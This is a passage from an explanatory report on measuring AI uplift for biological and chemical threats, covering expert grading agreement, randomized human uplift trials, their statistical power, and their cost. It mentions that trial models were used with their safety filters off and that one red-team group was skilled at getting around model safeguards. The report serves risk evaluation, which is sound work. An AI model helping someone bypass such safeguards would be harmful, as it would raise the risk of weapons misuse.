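which is far less impressive than 94.4 percent. The evaluators also judged which of two AI results was better, with a tie as a third option, and agreed only 56.9 percent of the time. Chance agreement there is about 33 percent, so kappa is 0.36. On these assumptions, the lower percentage reflects more real agreement.

The agreement expected by chance changes as models improve. If evaluators accepted 41 percent of the work, they would agree by chance only 52 percent of the time, so 94.4 percent agreement would be excellent. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and they suggest responding with more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations.

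If ties were rare in GDPval, chance agreement would be about 50 percent, and kappa would be 0.42 between two experts and 0.32 between an expert and the automated grader. The difference of five percentage points in raw agreement would be about a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

Experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, but an automated grader could agree with them more often than that without being a better judge. Suppose that in every comparison 82 percent of experts would prefer one document and 18 percent the other. Two experts picked at random would agree about 70 percent of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A grader that always chose the document most experts prefer would agree with a random expert 82 percent of the time.

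This happened in EuroExec, where the grader's orderings had a tau of 0.47 to 0.51 with those of individual experts, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the grader represents expert opinion better than an expert does, and attribute the result to the grader exaggerating differences between models. That is plausible, because a grader that put Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last on every question would match most experts fairly well, even if it failed to detect when Mistral Large gave the better answer.

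Experts disagree partly through carelessness and partly because they have different standards or knowledge. Each EuroExec expert's own checklist marks, scores and rankings agreed quite closely (0.67 to 0.77), so the experts seem to have had definite opinions that differed from their colleagues'. In a risk assessment, the minority may be right. If only one chemist out of three sees that a plan would work, an automated grader trained to match the majority would learn to overlook a risk that the developer needs to know about.

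### Reassembling the panel

These differences make a panel of experts hard to replace. Arnal and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours of expert time, and each expert took about five hours to grade all six models' answers to one question. The experts worked part-time and could leave whenever they liked. Arnal and colleagues warn that a new group would produce different numbers, so as they lose access to the original experts, they will be unable to add newer models without repeating the whole study.

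A different panel of experts might still rank the models in a similar order. When Arnal and colleagues compared the ten harshest experts with the ten most lenient, both groups ranked the models in much the same way, although the harsh group's grades did not clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5. Scores on a fixed scale depend more on the panel, since a stricter panel could give a new model a lower score than an earlier panel gave to an older, worse model.

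A new panel could grade some of the old answers alongside the new model's, without knowing which was which, to show how its standards differ from the old panel's. The panel might not need all 413 questions, because in EuroExec about 100 were typically enough to separate each model from the next at a significance level of 0.01. With two experts per question, that would still take about 1,000 hours for six models, and the panel would need more questions if the new model performed similarly to an old one.

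## How a human uplift trial works

Expert grades don't measure what other people can do with a model's help. To measure that, researchers must choose an AI system, a group of people, a task, and what the comparison group may use instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming all four instead of using the loose label "human uplift study". The choice of task alone can make a large difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, contrasts the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage, with another 2026 study in which it made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

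Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. When they published it in February 2026, it was the largest public trial of its kind.

### Choosing the people and the comparison

Participants should resemble the people the developer is worried about. Hong and colleagues recruited adults in the Boston area who had spent no more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of hands-on laboratory work. Most (81 percent) were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, so they knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, usually set both a minimum and a maximum level of training. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished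 a degree in the subject. The team invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

People with different backgrounds may benefit to different degrees. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), biology experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it. The difference for students was 0.25 points. But only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may be due more to the model than to their expertise.

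People in the control group should have whatever they would use without AI, which usually means the internet. In Active Site's trial, they could search the web, watch videos, and read textbooks, research papers and forums. They could not post questions or send messages, because someone might have solved the problem for them. A firewall blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

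Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

### Random assignment

Random assignment makes the group with AI and the group without it similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If participants could choose whether to use AI, the most capable might choose it more often, and researchers would mistake their ability for the model's help. At Active Site, an independent statistician assigned participants using numbers from a public source of randomness, so that any tampering would show.

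Random assignment evens out the differences between people only if a trial has enough participants. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared attack plans written by 12 teams of three. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had an AI model. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The internet-only teams' scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, while teams with and without AI differed by only 0.22 on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's makeup probably mattered much more than its access to AI.

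### A safe task in place of the dangerous one

Researchers need a harmless task that requires skills similar to an attacker's. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists criteria for such a task, based on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most importantly, no likely mistake should create a hazard. Few people should be able to finish the task without AI, so that AI has room to help. The task should also resemble something a plausible attacker would do, break into parts that people can attempt separately, and have an objective result. These requirements are hard to meet together. In the pilot, three of the five people without AI eventually completed the task, although experts had helped those who got stuck.

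Hong and colleagues used five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that participants could not combine them to produce anything dangerous. OpenAI took a similar precaution by using a different biological agent in each of its written tasks.

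This separation makes the trial less realistic. Participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, obtain materials, or set up a laboratory. The results show whether AI helps with individual skills, but a complete project would be harder for both groups.

### Blind assessment and a registered plan

Assessors who know which participants used AI may score them differently without meaning to. Participants at Active Site worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples. Staff then tested the samples without separating them by group, mostly with instruments.

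Blinding is harder with written work. OpenAI did not tell its graders who had used GPT-4, but answers written with the model tended to be longer and more detailed, so the graders may have been able to tell. The extra detail could also have raised scores without reflecting a real advantage, since people using only the internet did not always write down everything they found.

Researchers also need to say in advance which result will count, because a trial with many outcomes will often produce a significant one by chance. Suppose AI has no effect and researchers run five independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Researchers can correct for this by making each test stricter. After OpenAI did so, no difference was significant, but it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant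 if that had been the only test. Researchers who register a plan beforehand cannot choose between two such analyses after seeing the data.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. They registered a detailed statistical plan before anyone analysing the data learned who was in which group. They still changed some details. For example, they lowered the threshold for success on the virus task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They did this after the trial ended but while still blinded, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either group.

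### What happened at Active Site

The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Apart from safety training, staff gave them only a goal for each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. These were the completion rates, some of them worked out from the published differences and ratios:

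| Task | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
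| Cell, DNA and virus tasks all completed (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the main workflow, four with AI and five without. The *p*-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (keeping cells alive), where the *p*-value was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups unequal again, for example if AI kept some struggling participants from giving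 up. The main analysis therefore counted everyone who dropped out as a failure.

So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all.

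The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. This makes the lead much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were 22 independent coin tosses, in which case a result this lopsided in AI's favour would occur about once in 180,000 trials. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which is reasonable evidence of a benefit.

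AI seems to have helped people start tasks more than finish them. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no quicker to ask for the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the models had often given wrong advice. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But the people who used the models most were not significantly better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

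### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-positive risk the researchers accept. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which can detect only an improvement. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power they want, and is 0.842 for 80 percent power.

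Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the workflow. For 90 percent power, the formula gives 72 people per group, and their slightly different version gave about 75. Outside forecasters predicted lower completion rates, 12 and 27 percent, but they also overestimated the novices.

The actual rate in the control group was 6.6 percent. If AI doubled it to 13.2 percent, a trial with 80 percent power would need

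*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

people per group, and this trial had about 77. The test that Hong and colleagues used is stricter than this formula assumes when successes are rare, so the true requirement would be somewhat higher. By their own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed such an effect nearly two times in three. With 77 people per group, the formula gives 80 percent power only if AI roughly triples the completion rate, to about 20 percent.

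The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two success rates. When success is rare, even doubling the rate adds only a few percentage points. A small trial can still be enough when the control group has a low success rate. If nobody succeeded without AI and 10 percent succeeded with it, about 56 people per group would be enough. But at Active Site, the workflow was very hard for both groups. Even for cell culture, where successes were common, a trial would need about 157 people per group for 80 percent power to detect a difference as large as the one observed.

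### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A significance test assesses whether the data would be surprising if AI had no effect. If they would not be, AI may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to show one. The interval around the estimate is more informative. For the main outcome in the Active Site trial, it runs from about a quarter of the control group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. The result is compatible with AI considerably reducing novices' chances, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

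To show that uplift is negligible, researchers would have to decide the smallest uplift that matters, then run a trial large enough to rule it out. This trial did not rule out a doubling, which might matter, but it is useful evidence against very large effects. The interval for the main outcome extends to a gain of about 7 percentage points, so mid-2025 models probably did not enable even one in ten novices to complete the workflow in eight weeks. Whether a 7-point gain would be acceptable depends partly on how many people might attempt the real task.

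Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 20 percent risk of missing a real effect. OpenAI questions this convention for safety testing because the consequences of missing a danger are serious. If researchers accepted a 20 percent risk of each error, *z*₁ would also be 0.842, and detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would take about 115 people per group instead of 250. The trial would be much cheaper, but it would still need about 50 percent more people per group than Active Site had.

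### Earlier trials

The earlier trials had the same problem and fewer participants. The AI models they tested are long out of date, so the results below are mainly of historical interest.

| History | People | AI model | Task | Result with AI compared with internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 (Mouton and colleagues) | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | Two models from summer 2023 | Write an attack plan in seven weeks | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale (*p* = 0.64) |
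| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Five written tasks in up to five hours | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students on a 10-point scale, not significant |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 10 staff without laboratory experience | ChatGPT o1 | A three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 succeeded against 1 of 5 at the first attempt, and 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 after two |

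Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the differences in the RAND and OpenAI studies could have been statistically significant with many more participants. In the RAND study, the teams with AI scored slightly lower, so a significant difference would have meant that AI was a disadvantage. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

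RAND's extra teams also show how misleading a few cases can be. A team skilled at getting around models' safeguards produced the highest-scoring plan of all 15, but its members had relied mainly on careful reading of the scientific literature, so the score is weak evidence that models give skilled users dangerous help. Only four experts scored the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

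The Los Alamos pilot was so small that almost no result could have been statistically significant. With one success among the five people in the control group, all five people with AI would have had to succeed at the first attempt to bring the *p*-value below 0.05. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests. While preparing the pilot, they noticed something that a success rate would have hidden, which was that one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. But a developer deciding whether uplift exceeds a threshold still needs an estimate of its size.

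### Testing against a threshold

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, built such a threshold into their study, published in July 2026. They tested a model before its release by asking 527 participants to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. For each of the four kinds of threat, they divided people into three groups of roughly 45. One group planned with only the internet, and another had the model from the start. The third planned with only the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.

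This design let the researchers compare first-day plans written without the model to plans written with it from the start, and each revised plan to its own first draft. Specialists in the relevant science and in security scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10 percent of the scoring scale in both comparisons. The size requirement matters because even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant in a large enough study.

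Only the radiological plans met this standard. For chemical threats, the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but not the science. The specialists also judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's for 69 percent of the chemical plans written with the model and 68 percent of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Expert-quality advice therefore did not reliably predict whether people would produce better plans than they could with the internet.

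Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement between first and revised plans may have come from having a second day to work on them. Requiring a positive result in both comparisons guards against this, but makes a real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real uplift and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. Finding no material uplift for the other three threats is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

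Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists had to estimate whether they would work. Amazon still responded to the radiological result by giving the model further safety training and updating the filters around it before releasing it more widely. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. That result is more reassuring the smaller the uplift the second test could have detected.

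## Whether human studies deserve to be the standard

Researchers treat human uplift trials as the gold standard because a well-run trial measures how access to AI changes what people achieve. A benchmark measures only the model, and users can badly misjudge how much AI helped them. But a trial of a dangerous ability has to use volunteers instead of attackers and a harmless task instead of the real one, so it is also a proxy, though a closer one.

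### Predictions that trials overturned

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median virologist expected 40 percent of novices with AI and 30 percent of those without it to complete the workflow. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 16 and 8 percent. The actual figures were about 5 percent with AI and 7 percent without it. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them.

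Software developers misjudged AI even after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers defined each task before this assignment, AI could not make them look more productive by leading them to write longer code or split the work into smaller pieces.

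The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39 and 38 percent. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out why AI had slowed down the programmers in their trial, and found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations. They do not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. An earlier experiment they cite found a 56 percent speedup when people built a very simple web server. Both results could be right, since AI may speed up a small exercise and slow down an expert's work on a large, familiar program. A trial can therefore be a standard only for people and tasks like those it studied.

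### When people will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to cut the original developers' time by 18 percent and the new developers' by 4 percent, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

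This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

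METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to include, but it would deter more developers from taking part and make effects harder to detect.

In a separate exploratory study, METR (2026) estimated the speedup from AI without running a trial. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. The second trial's estimates, which METR regards as likely lower limits, correspond to speedups of 1.04 to 1.22 times. The two studies covered different people,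 but the gap between their estimates shows how much precision METR lost when it could no longer run a clean trial. Risk researchers will face the same difficulty if they recruit specialists who already rely on AI.

### Volunteers in place of attackers

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends checking how similar a harmless task is to the malicious one it represents. The choice of task may matter a lot. According to a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's planning trial, while the company's laboratory study found no evidence of uplift. But the laboratory study had only eight participants, so it could easily have missed an effect.

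Critics argue that the Active Site trial tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. A developer that waited for novices to succeed would notice the danger late. Past attackers were not all novices. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a biodefence researcher.

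One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be about 300 such people in the United States, but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice before experts posed the greater danger. The difference might be that large if almost no novice can finish the work, and nobody knows whether experts and novices are equally likely to want to do it. This estimate therefore doesn't settle which group matters more, and a trial of novices leaves the question about experts unanswered.

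Experts also differ so much in experience that two small groups may not be comparable. Each expert could instead do one task with AI and a similar one without it, much as METR's developers did. An essay from METR (2026), by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, recommends piloting expert studies now. It warns that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure.

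Another criticism is that Active Site barred both groups from posting on forums or emailing anyone, whereas a real novice could ask a scientist for help under a false pretext. The restriction did not favour either group, but it may have changed the size of the effect, since AI might help people less if they can also ask an expert. Researchers could instead let both groups use every realistic resource and withhold only AI from one, but then a stranger who answered a question from the control group might have got the answer from a chatbot.

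Critics also point out that Active Site supplied commercial models with their safety filters switched off, which an attacker could not easily get. An attacker might instead take a downloadable model and train it further on biology. However, downloadable models tend to follow the best commercial ones after a delay, so the trial may approximate what downloadable models will soon offer, although it did not test what the extra training could add.

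Volunteers may be less determined than attackers and less practised with AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also found that between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the control group came to think it would have helped more. Participants always know whether they have AI, so expectations like these could affect how hard they try.

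### Keeping AI away from the control group

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the trial will understate AI's effect. If a share *c* of them do so and benefit as much as the AI group, the measured difference will be (1 − *c*) times the true one. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, which would have reduced the measured effect by at most about 5 percent, provided that nobody else in the group used AI.

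In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found the fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks, the researchers logged every AI query on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Most people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat or to try as hard as an attacker would. Paying for success would make their motivation more realistic but cheating more tempting.

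Some study participants encounter AI without looking for it. Active Site blocked the AI summaries in search results, while METR let developers in the condition without AI use ordinary search engines, which sometimes rely on AI. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard for automated tests, but they add provisional points on uplift studies that cover AI in search results, AI use after hours, incentives, information sharing between participants, and what the study has the statistical power to show.

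### What practitioners find hard

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biology to education. The team included researchers from the Active Site and RAND trials, who knew the problems first-hand. The team identified nine difficulties, most of them familiar from trials in other fields.

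The difficulty most specific to AI is that the model can change during the trial. One interviewee saw a model refuse more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. At Active Site, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models.

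The comparison group also changes over time as AI becomes part of ordinary tools. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each of four successive models raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, and each trial gives the control group the previous model. Each trial would show an uplift of only 5 points, even though the rate had risen by 20 in total. Researchers can avoid this by always using a control group without AI, but that comparison becomes less realistic every year.

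Other interviewees worried about how people use the results. One warned that a trial, like an automated test, covers only some of the routes to a weapon. Another complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single trial can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may have missed difficulties that arise mainly inside companies.

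### Thirty-three guidelines

In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* set out 33 guidelines for dealing with such problems. They include tracking who actually uses AI, giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and reporting harms as well as benefits.

Under the strictest guideline, researchers would need a *p*-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before making a new claim about what AI causes. Detecting a doubling of Active Site's success rate with a one-sided test would then take about 470 people per group instead of about 250. The rule makes sense for claims about productivity, where an early false result could mislead a young field. In risk assessment, it would reduce false alarms but miss more dangers, and missing a danger is the worse mistake. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its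 interval, and they suggest equivalence tests, which can support a claim that an effect is negligible. Both would be more useful than the stricter threshold to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies, as the paper acknowledges.

### Watching how people use AI

Romero-Severson and colleagues consider people too varied for significance tests. They want observers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and to give these observations as much weight as the success rate. Developers could then turn the points where AI helped or misled people into cheap tests for later models.

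The Active Site trial supports part of this argument, since the participants' notebooks changed the explanation for their failures. But researchers can address differences between people by recruiting more of them. They still need to compare groups, because an observer who watches a novice succeed with AI can't tell whether that person would have succeeded without it.

The Los Alamos team also has a rule of thumb for study size. If a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. It is not clear why the chance of giving up should equal the chance of uplift. Even if it did, a group of 100 would have only a 63 percent chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and reaching 95 percent would take about 300 people.

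The 33 guidelines recommend screen recordings, chat logs and interviews alongside the main comparison. Researchers can use these observations to explain how AI helps and suggest where a safeguard might work.

### Claims a trial can anchor

The guidelines' template for a well-supported claim includes the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect. For Active Site, the claim would be roughly that among Boston-area novices, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate for three harmless laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone, with a wide margin of uncertainty. A trial can support a claim like this, and can also show what novices manage without AI, which experts had disputed, and whether a benchmark overstates how much AI helps them.

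Extending the claim to attackers is harder. If students with little at stake succeed with AI, a determined novice probably could too, but might also have succeeded without it, so the uplift could be smaller. A null result is weaker evidence about attackers than a positive one, because attackers may have more time, better tools or more practice with AI. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers say they deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and they claim only "some confidence there was not a large effect". The METR essay calls trials "first among equals" and says nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

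A trial can't establish the probability of a catastrophe either, since that also depends on how many people would attempt one and what else might stop them. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. After learning the Active Site results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the control group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7 percent. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore only roughly doubled their original median.

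## Cost, duration and how often each is rerun on new models

A trial can serve as a reference for cheaper tests only if its results still apply to the models people are using when it finishes. The cost and length of trials limit how often that happens.

### What each measurement costs

SecureBio estimates that building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A well-powered laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio thinks safety researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but not for every model or even every generation of models.

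A rough calculation suggests these estimates are plausible. Participants in Active Site's trial had 39 four-hour sessions. A similar trial with two groups of 250 people, roughly enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, would take up to 78,000 hours of participants' time. Paying them an assumed $25 an hour would cost almost $2 million, excluding staff, materials and laboratory space.

Rerunning an exam is very cheap by comparison. Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens on each of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. At $50 per million tokens, the price Anthropic's outside reviewers used for Mythos 5.1, one run would cost $322 and ten runs about $3,200. SecureBio warns that the cost can still be significant if testers let a model reason at great length.

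Developers have to pay for expert grading again with each model, so its total cost is higher than either figure. The main GDPval results took 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each. At $150 to $250 an hour, the rate the reviewers assumed for scientists, the grading would cost at least $300,000 to $500,000 per model, as much as many benchmarks cost to build.

Automated tests need replacing, too. The tasks behind METR's best-known measure of AI progress mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models advance, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses for its lower risk threshold. For the higher threshold, it has replaced two of its three tests with three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. A new test may also need a new human baseline. OpenAI recruited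 19 scientists for the baseline on one test and 12 for another. The price of a rerun therefore understates the cost of automated testing. For example, building a $200,000 benchmark that lasts for five models adds $40,000 per model to the cost of running it.

### How far models move while a trial is under way

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of how much AI improved in those six months. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it would therefore grow by a factor of

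2^(*t*/3.6),

which is 3.2 for the six months between the end of the trial and its publication. The table continues the calculation.

| Date | Event | Time horizon compared with August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Active Site trial ends | 1 |
| February 2026 | Results of the trial come out | 3.2 times as long |
| April 2026 | SecureBio tests GPT-5.5 before its release | 4.7 times |
| June 2026 | OpenAI gives selected organisations GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.9 times |
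| August 2026 | OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 times |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 12 times |

These figures assume a constant doubling time. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, which implies a doubling time closer to 4.2 months. However, METR used harder tasks for the later estimate. At that rate, the horizon would have grown 2.7-fold between the end of the trial and its publication. On either estimate, a team that repeated the trial every year would test models with time horizons roughly seven to ten times as long as those of the models in the previous trial.

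Automated tests can be rerun at this pace. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and ran its knowledge exams and agentic tasks on the model. It ran a similar set of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its experts also questioned that model by hand. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August without changing the version number, it assessed the update separately and again treated it as High, the lower of its two danger levels, in both biology and cybersecurity.

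A time horizon three times as long does not mean that AI became three times as useful to a novice in a laboratory. The measure concerns software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains, and it covers only what an AI does alone.

Biology scores have not risen in step with software skills. In an internal security test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one of 22 targets and Astra broke into ten. But the two models scored almost the same, 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra, at predicting how changes to a gene-therapy virus affect its assembly. On SecureBio's exam of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, Sol scored 67.6 percent and Astra 61.6 percent. Astra did improve on biology tasks that involve a lot of computing. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild published biological AI tools, Sol reached 69 percent of the original tools' performance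 and a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 percent. The time horizon is therefore a reason to doubt that a 2025 trial still describes current models, but it can't be used to predict what a new trial would find.

### OpenAI's two tiers of testing

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a scheme that combines automated tests with human studies. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous models, that it releases models more often than before and needs tests it can run at that pace.

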